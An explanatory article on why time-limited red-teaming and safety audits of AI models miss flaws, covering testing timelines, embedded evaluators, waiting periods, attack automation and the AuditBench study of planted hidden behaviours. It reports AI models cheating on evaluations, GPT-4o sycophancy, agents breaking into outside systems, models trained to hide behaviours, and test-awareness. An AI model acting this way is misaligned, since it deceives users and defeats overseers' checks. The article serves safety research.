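# Why time-limited red-teaming and safety audits of AI systems miss flaws, and how to miss fewer

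## What is a missed flaw, and why can no test find them all?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, in order to learn how it can fail. AI companies do it before they release a model, and government institutes, hired specialists, competition entrants and other AI models do it too. A safety audit is broader. It examines an AI system, its records or its safeguards, and ends in a judgement about safety. Both have deadlines, and neither finds every flaw. Testers miss some flaws through bad luck, and others because of where they expect trouble and when they decide they have seen enough.

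*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. The term later spread to computer security and from there to AI, losing some precision along the way. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) points out that this definition doesn't specify which risks to test for, who should test, with what resources, or what should happen to the findings. It compares six exercises, most of them at AI companies, and finds goals ranging from specific national-security risks to anything "harmful".

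"Audit" has a more precise formal definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The paper separates evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. In everyday usage, people also call many smaller exercises safety audits.

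In an invented example, a pharmacy chain has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and can look up a customer's prescriptions. Two testers have a week to test it. They don't know that the chatbot sometimes recommends a child's next dose too soon when a parent has been chatting for some time, mixes Spanish with English, and mentions having already given the child one dose.

That fault is a flaw, meaning a behaviour or weakness that the testers would report if they saw and understood it. A miss is a flaw that was present and within the scope of the test but that the testers didn't report. If they report no flaws at all, the week's result is clean. Testers can also report nine other problems and still miss this one.

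What counts as a flaw depends on the testers' judgement, so two competent teams can read the same transcript and disagree about whether it shows one. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. The dosing fault is not one of these disputed risks.

### Why the space never runs out

A vocabulary of only a thousand words allows 10^60 different twenty-word messages. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, even in a one-turn conversation. The chatbot's answers also depend on earlier turns, the customer's records, the operator's instructions to the model, and whatever its tools return. The dosing fault occurs only with a particular combination of these, and nobody has a list of the combinations.

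A better method can't remove the problem in general. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves this for AI agents, which are language models that can run programs. The paper constructs an agent that runs a harmless program on its input and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is dangerous on a given input therefore requires predicting whether the harmless program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

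The theorem may not apply to real systems, because they have limited time and memory. Franco and Gershenson accept that with caps on memory, the size of values and running time, an agent must eventually stop or repeat itself, and safety becomes decidable, provided the caps also apply to what counts as a dangerous program. But the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer with limited memory can solve, and the only general procedure is to simulate the agent and watch. These are worst-case results about all possible agents, so it may still be possible to prove that one simple agent is safe. For two people with a week, the theorem hardly matters anyway, because the arithmetic in the previous paragraphs shows that they would run out of time long before they reached the limits of computability.

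Tests can also miss flaws by chance. A language model normally picks each next word partly at random, so the same message can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Suppose the chatbot gives the bad dosing advice one time in five when all the conditions hold. A tester who sets up exactly the right conversation and tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With ten tries, that chance falls to about 11%.

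The effect is large in practice. NIST, the US standards agency, lists repeated attempts among the lessons of its experiments on agent hijacking, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent carries them out. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that when the US AI Safety Institute, NIST's testing unit at the time, repeated the same attacks on the same models, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Trying each attack only once would have overstated the models' resistance, because some attacks failed the first time by chance.

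### Four places to lose a flaw

A flaw gets into a report only if the testers reach a situation in which it can occur, it appears while they are there, they recognise it, and they report it.

Most of the theory is about reaching a flaw, which means testing an input that triggers it. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, and a buyer who drives in snow on nearly every trip. If one test input in a thousand triggers a flaw, a tester who samples at random needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Good testers choose their inputs instead, and this helps because real flaws usually have a pattern. For example, a thoughtful tester could imagine a bilingual parent with a feverish child. But Srivastava also proves that if the triggers are scattered without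 any pattern, choosing inputs cleverly gains nothing in the worst case.

Time pressure may cause testers to miss flaws. Feffer and colleagues describe crowdworkers on a time limit who kept probing one risk area because harmful outputs came easily there, and left harder areas alone. Testers who can only send messages to a model also can't check everything. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) examined 56 safety claims from the published documentation of two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that prompting could test only 29 of them. Of the other 27, 18 concerned internal or otherwise unobservable behaviour, or evaluation processes that an outsider can't check through conversation.

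The second step is where randomness does its damage. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it.

Recognizing a flaw is often hard, even after a test has triggered it. In one NIST evaluation, agents had to solve hacking exercises by retrieving a secret string. GPT-5 found one string in a write-up on the internet and submitted it. The answer was correct, so the score alone would have counted it as a success, and the cheating was visible only in the transcript. Analysis of the transcripts found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's o3. Teams with more transcripts than they can read often have another AI model read them, but *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) warns that such a judge can have blind spots. Human readers miss things too. Radiologists, for instance, are more likely to miss a second abnormality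 once they have found a first, an effect known as satisfaction of search.

In a well-documented miss from 2025, the last two steps failed together. In late April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), internal experts had spent significant time with the model before launch, and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned with tone and style. Formal evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against these results and launched the update.

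So the testers had seen the flaw and half recognised it. But they reported only a feeling, which counted for less than the metrics. Another week of the same testing would probably have produced more reports of the same feeling.

### What more time buys

Put invented numbers on the pharmacy test. The testers have a 0.5 chance of reaching the right kind of conversation. If they reach it, the flaw has a 0.6 chance of appearing in the tries they make. If it appears, they recognise it with probability 0.8, and if they recognise it, it gets into the report with probability 0.9. Multiplied together:

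0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.22

No single step looks terrible, and yet the team misses this flaw more than three times in four.

If the testers had a second week, as good as the first and independent of it, they could spend it on new situations, which would raise the first number to 0.75, or on repeating the conversations they had already tried, which would raise the second to 0.84.

| | Reach | Appear | Recognise | Report | Flaw gets into the report |
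|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original week | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Second week on new situations | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Second week on repeats | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited time for both | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Original week, perfect recognition | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

More time mainly improves the first two steps, and in this example it cannot raise the total above 0.72. It helps recognition a little if the testers use it to reread transcripts, but it does almost nothing to get a finding recorded when someone is reluctant to write it down. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because testers who repeat their first week's habits in the second will gain less than the table shows.

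### Finding and not finding

One transcript in which the chatbot recommends the early dose proves that the flaw exists, but a thousand transcripts without it don't prove that the flaw is absent. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded after a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there are none. It therefore describes red-teaming results as a "snapshot" of possible outcomes under specific conditions. CSET adds that people often take a promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem with audits as an "expectations gap" between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor's mandate covers.

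Franco and Gershenson's construction has the same asymmetry. A tester who runs their agent and sees the first program finish knows that the dangerous one comes next. Until that happens, the tester does not yet know whether the agent is safe on that input, and no procedure can list all the inputs on which it is safe.

In a public competition whose data NIST helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and they hijacked every model at least once. A contestant who stopped after a few dozen attempts on one model could easily have found no flaw in it.

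Unless the grader misread the output, a find proves that a flaw exists, but it doesn't show much about how often the flaw will occur in use. A long and varied search that finds nothing is evidence against any flaw it would probably have found. The strength of that evidence depends on the search effort and on how frequently the flaw occurs. Feffer and colleagues doubted that red-teaming could serve as a guarantee, yet in all six of their cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

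### Misses and gaps in scope

If the pharmacy had asked for a test in English only, the dosing fault would be outside the test's scope. The testers would then have missed nothing, but the child would still get the second dose too soon.

Better searching can find flaws that a test missed within its scope, but not risks that the scope left out, and scopes leave out a lot. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing processes use only English, and that red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the larger system around it. CSET likewise points out that an app built on a language model may exchange data with a weather service or a search engine, and that testing the model alone won't expose failures in how they interact. Franco and Gershenson prove an abstract version of this, in which agents that are each safe alone can become unsafe together. Auditors of whole companies also face what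 Brundage and colleagues call the "completeness problem", the difficulty of confirming that the company has shown them every relevant system.

A flaw introduced by an update after the audit also doesn't count as missed, because it wasn't there to find. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems.

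A missed flaw can be hard to distinguish from a gap in scope. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so the problem was outside the scope of its formal tests. But its hands-on testers had the open-ended job of judging how the model behaved, so for them it was a miss. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports name the significant risk areas a team knowingly left unprobed. A team can do that only if someone wrote the scope down beforehand. If the brief was just to look for anything "harmful", nobody can tell afterwards whether the testers missed a flaw or were never asked to look for it.

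## How much time do testers of AI models get, and who decides?

Outside testers of the most capable AI models have mostly had between three working days and three weeks before a release. The model's developer decides how long, because it sets the release date and chooses when to give testers access.

Most of the published figures come from system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. The blogger miclchen collected them for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model, and spot-checked the result. The collection covers only cases with a published duration, so it may not be typical of the industry. The last row below comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do.

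| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
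| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, including the Easter weekend. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR's testing of GPT-5 came closest to this. METR received the first version of the model 20 business days before launch, although it is unclear whether METR kept access for the whole period.

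The number of testers is harder to find. Microsoft's red team had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 over several weeks, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so it is not really an outside tester.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, rather than the months they used to get. The company replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests.

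Since then, access has improved more than time has. In August 2025, METR's head, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given evaluators much more access to GPT-5 than usual, which allowed a more meaningful evaluation (Transformer, *GPT-5 is no slowdown*). For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR had the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire about risks (METR, 2026). Earlier testers often worked on unfinished versions. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The think tank IAPS still considers both time and access too limited. Its *Evaluation Awareness* argues that the main outside evaluators, including the US government's testing centre, can't yet test rigorously.

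Companies also have some control over what testers publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5. METR accepts no payment for such work, but it discloses that companies have given it access and free use of their models.

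METR can avoid these terms by testing models that anyone can download, as it did with several from the Chinese company DeepSeek and with Alibaba's Qwen family. No company sets a deadline for these tests, but the models are already in public use.

### Where the days go

The main dates for GPT-5 are public. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That left less than a week for anything METR found after the preliminary results to influence the launch.

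The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows in more detail how testers spend such a period. The evaluation lasted two weeks, with ten days between the first version and the preliminary findings. METR ran agents on 170 tasks. OpenAI's interface lacked an option that METR's software normally used, so each step used more of the computing budget. Broken or ambiguous tasks caused some failures, and METR recalculated its results without seven of those tasks. It also had another AI model search 385 runs for cheating, and staff re-scored the clear cases by hand. METR had not finished a fair comparison with OpenAI's own agent software when the assessment ended. It had no independent check on OpenAI's assurances about how the model was trained, and assumed they were true.

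METR was measuring abilities here, not hunting for flaws, but red-teamers have the same chores. Suppose the pharmacy chain gives its two testers ten working days before a launch date that can't move:

- Access arrives two days late.
- Setting up accounts, test customers and logging takes a day and a half.
- Halfway through, the chain sends an updated chatbot, and repeating the important checks takes another day and a half.
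- Writing the report and getting the chain's lawyers to approve it takes two days.

That leaves three days for searching. Another day's delay in access would leave only two, because the other chores would still take as long. A 20-day period with the same chores would leave 13 days, more than four times the original three. These numbers are invented, and real teams do some of the work in parallel. Still, a small change in the schedule can greatly change how long testers spend looking for flaws, even if they find less in the later days of a search than in the early ones.

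Testers can lose most of a very short testing period when the developer sends them a new version of the model. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models scheme (covertly work against their developers), received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. That seems better than reporting no problems based on whatever tests were ready.

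Testers may also need time for analysis after the tests end. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. It exploited faults in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Counting the cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270. METR didn't consider either figure robust. A team that had scheduled time only for running the tests would have had no time to discover that its estimate depended on how it counted the cheating.

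### Testing from inside the company

Giving testers more days before release wouldn't help with a flaw that does its damage earlier. METR made this argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Before a powerful model is released, staff may misuse it, it may act against its developers, or thieves may steal it.

The argument gained force in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September, holds that tests of the final version could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives three reasons why such tests fall short:

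- Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, for instance if the model tries to corrupt the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester who only sends messages to the model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it.
- Models increasingly recognise tests, and may behave better in them.

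Apollo's remedy is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. METR reached a similar view about one particular risk after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It was reassured that OpenAI had detected the model's fairly open misbehaviour. But a later model with fewer visible problems might only have learned to hide them, and METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot rule that out.

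Companies have partly accepted the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, and wants legislation to require them across the industry. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November 2026. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. METR, another of the four groups, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.

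This is much more calendar time than eight days. Whether it is enough depends partly on what the testers can access. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, and that selected records for selected questions fall short of it. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In return, Apollo may tell readers how these limits affect its conclusions.

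Greater access can therefore make a report harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access, and METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, so readers have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. Close working relationships also raise doubts about independence. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement with Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four groups, looked a lot like contract work.

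Six people working for four months also adds up to 24 person-months of staff time at a single company, and they will spend some of it learning how the company works. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn, but argues that understanding scheming takes different skills, which one group can pool and use at several companies. Such groups are small, though, and demand for them may soon grow. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

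Embedding evaluators may also achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns. Experts working inside OpenAI sensed that something was off about an update to GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway.

### Waiting periods

With a fixed minimum wait, the company would no longer decide how long testing lasts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes that no version of a covered model should do any internal work except safety testing until a set number of days after the developer files that version's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the developer changes the model, the fingerprint changes too, so the developer can't file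 one version and use another. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, since more capable models may have problems that take longer to surface.

The rule would apply once any version of a new model was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Developers could keep training during the wait, because annawang expected that blocking training would lead them to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, an auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

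A rule that delays a new model's public release should also cover internal use, because otherwise the company can still use the model in its own research during the delay. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes delaying public release unless the delay also applies to development and internal use.

Amodei has proposed a similar wait, but his aim is to stop AI from speeding up its own development too fast. A company would at first have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. As a trial, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research on future models' capabilities. This may give testers more time, but Anthropic could still begin other internal uses at once, which annawang's rule would prevent.

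Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The two estimates aren't independent, since both come from models built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

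The small numbers disappoint these writers, who want to slow AI down. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. The same numbers are more encouraging for testers, because if they are roughly right, companies could give testers two months with each major model and delay progress only fairly modestly. The delay would matter more to a company whose rivals don't wait, and Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

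A more practical objection is that a fixed waiting period doesn't make anyone look for flaws. If outside testers get access on day 55 of 60, they have five days. If the company's own safety staff spend the first month finishing the report on the previous model, they lose a month of testing too. A regulator who wants the time used would also have to set who gets access, on which day, and with how much staff and computing power. As an alternative, annawang mentions ending the wait when the developer meets some condition instead of on a set date. That ties the wait to actual work, but someone then has to define how much testing is enough, and the developer has good reason to want an easy definition.

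Even if testers use the wait well, it covers only one period in a model's life. The UK AISI, the government institute in the table above, suggests testing repeatedly instead, when a model overtakes the previous best, when it gets new tools or a major update, and when outside advances let users get new abilities from it.

### What automation changes

Software can reduce the time testers spend setting up attacks. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) report that an AI agent cuts red-teaming work from weeks to hours. Without the agent, a specialist spends those weeks assembling attacks by hand: choosing a method, writing code to run it, adding ways to disguise the request, and setting up something to score the replies. With the agent, the specialist describes a goal in ordinary language. The agent picks from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways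 of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers, runs the attack, and drafts the findings.

In their case study, the team attacked Meta's Llama Scout model, trying, for example, to get it to write a guide to deploying ransomware. One method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, has a language model write several versions of a request, drop the weak ones and refine the promising ones. About 85% of the attacks succeeded, and the team wrote no code of its own.

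In the pharmacy example, set-up and repeated checks took three of the ten days. If an agent did both in a few hours, the testers would have nearly twice as much time to search for flaws. They could also try each conversation many more times, which would help them find flaws that appear only one time in five.

But the 85% is the share of attacks that worked, not the share of Llama Scout's flaws that the agent found. The agent starts from goals that a person gives it. If asked to make the chatbot recommend a child's next dose too soon, it could quickly try different languages, personas and long conversations, and it might well find a combination that works. It is much less likely to find that flaw if nobody has thought of dosing. The scoring has a similar weakness, because a scorer that looks for weapons advice and insults may pass a polite, wrong answer about paracetamol.

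All three authors work at Dreadnode, the company that makes the agent and the software it runs on, so they have a commercial interest in the headline figure. A more convincing test would give the agent and a skilled human team the same system with planted flaws, and count what each found per day.

Testers could use the time that automation saves to search for more flaws, or the company could use it to release the model earlier. OpenAI cited greater efficiency as part of its explanation when it defended its shorter testing periods in April 2025.

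## How often do auditors miss a flaw that is known to be there?

Testers can't easily tell from a test's results whether a shorter or more automated version would miss more flaws. A miss rate is the number of flaws missed divided by the number present, and after an ordinary test nobody knows either number. If the two testers of the pharmacy chatbot report nine problems, there may have been ten to find, or ninety.

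Auditors occasionally discover a miss later. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident in a set that the search had overlooked. The search had therefore caught at most three-quarters of the incidents, since there may be others that nobody has found.

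Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a system, not telling the testers what it is, and counting how many of them report it. Suppose the pharmacy chain built the dosing fault into a copy of its chatbot and gave the copy to ten pairs of testers for a week each. If seven pairs failed to report the fault, the miss rate would be 70% for that fault, those testers and that amount of time. With only ten pairs, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

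Hiring hundreds of pairs would cost too much, and people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. The largest experiment of this kind therefore uses AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others need a particular context. Some models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally, and others lean towards Russia's interests when they discuss policy.

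Of the four models that share a behaviour, two learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described researchers discovering the behaviour in the model. Models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the team trained them not to. For this step, the team gave one model in each pair only examples of evasive answers and trained the other with a tougher procedure called KTO, which also penalised the original confessions.

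The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The team told it that someone had planted a specific behaviour in the target model and that its job was to find it. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had an extra tool. Automatic messages prompted it to keep going until it had written 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 English words), not counting tool output. It then narrowed its findings to at most ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran this 16 times for each target model and tool set, for a total of 896 runs per tool set.

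With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, even though it knew a flaw was there.

| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
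| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| "Honesty" steering | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's side of the conversation. Prefilling fixes the first words of its reply. Each can bring out things the model has learned not to say as an assistant. Agents that had to invent their own inputs for these methods did no better than agents with chat alone. Agents did better when they had a helper, a second model that wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, ran them all and returned the results.

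Success rates varied widely between targets. Models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across tools. Models that had learned from demonstrations and been trained with KTO were the hardest, at 22.2%. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

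The best tool's 58.0% is less impressive when broken down by training method. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own flaw is likely to reproduce some of that material when it continues a text, but natural flaws aren't usually documented so heavily.

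How often agents found a flaw also depended on the behaviour. With chat alone, they found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. They found a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs, even among the easiest group of models. Prefilling with a helper raised that to 15 of 16. The 35.5% figure averages over flaws that agents nearly always found and others that they hardly ever found, so it isn't the chance of finding a typical flaw. A different choice of 14 behaviours would have given a different number.

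### Why useful tools often didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator, by having a model judge whether the tool's output pointed towards the planted behaviour. They give three reasons why some tools did well in this check but helped the agent little.

Agents often didn't use a useful tool. When they had text completion but no helper, they never called the tool in two-thirds of runs. Agents working alone found some behaviours in only about 15% of runs, though these came out reliably when the helper did the work. When agents could prefill the target's response, they often chose opening words that the target would probably have used anyway.

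Tools also distracted the investigator agents. The clearest example is Petri, an open-source auditing agent that turns short instructions into test conversations of up to 15 turns and has a judge score them. The team ran Petri's first version on every target with 106 standard instructions, and gave the investigator agents summaries of the 50 highest-scoring conversations. Success fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behaviour. Agents with Petri's results found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but they found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60.

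The summaries seem to have hurt by changing how agents questioned the target. In the transcripts, agents that read them questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which agents with chat alone almost never considered. Petri's standard instructions mostly set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and few of the 14 behaviours are related to that. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a tool built for other risks than against Petri itself. Honesty steering, which alters the target's internal activity to push it towards honest answers, did more harm than the summaries because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

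In other runs the agent had good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One target becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool that reads the model's internal features found several features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding.

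In terms of the four steps a flaw has to pass, the first two reasons mostly kept agents from reaching the flaw, and the third kept them from recognising it. Every agent had the same budget, so lack of time can't explain why some tools made results worse.

### What the percentages leave out

Investigators built on today's leading models would very likely miss fewer flaws than Haiku 4.5 did, but it's hard to guess how many fewer. A better model should be better at inferring the right hypothesis from clues, but it can't identify a behaviour it never triggers.

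A newer tool has raised the score a little with the same kind of investigator. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on that gets a new model with the same base to describe what it has learned to do. Agents with the add-on succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% with the next-best tool. The add-on produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, so here too agents failed to use much of the evidence. The 59% probably isn't comparable with the 58.0% in the table, because the AuditBench team appears to have corrected some of its models afterwards.

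Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of their investigation transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted. In about a fifth of them, the target model continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message. This happened because 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The team fixed the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. Their collection of models was built around known flaws but had also contained one they didn't know about, and an agent that reported it would have earned no credit. A miss rate measured on planted flaws therefore applies only to those flaws, not to any others in the model.

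Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because in a real audit somebody has to follow up the nine wrong ones. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) used a stricter test on 14 AuditBench models. An AI auditor read a sample of a model's answers, then wrote one short description of its hidden behaviour or concluded that there was none. Under the most favourable prompt for these models, it identified the behaviour exactly in 62% of cases after reading 50 answers. After three answers, its description was at least partly right in only 38% of cases. It also raised false alarms. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that a normal model was normal. AuditBench can't measure this kind of error because all its models have a planted flaw and the agents know it.

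AuditBench also cannot show whether finding one flaw makes an agent miss the next, since each model has only one. The automatic messages even instructed agents to keep searching if they were certain they had found it. Shenoy and colleagues did test their add-on with a model that had 52 planted habits, all serving a single hidden aim of exploiting biases in the system that scored its answers in training. Across 100 questions, the model with the add-on described 16 of the habits, compared with two without it, but never mentioned the aim.

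### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

The evidence is mixed. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave traces. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers used synthetic documents to teach models false facts, and asking the models whether they had any surprising beliefs often exposed the false beliefs. Words like "surprising" were far more common in the documents than in ordinary web text. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the way researchers plant a flaw strongly affects how well tools that read a model's internals find it, and that narrowly trained models seem to make those tools look better than they are.

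Something similar happened in AuditBench, where agents with user sampling and a helper caught the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The clue was that the models, when writing the user's part, invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This habit was left over from training, and a flaw with a more diffuse origin might not leave such a clue.

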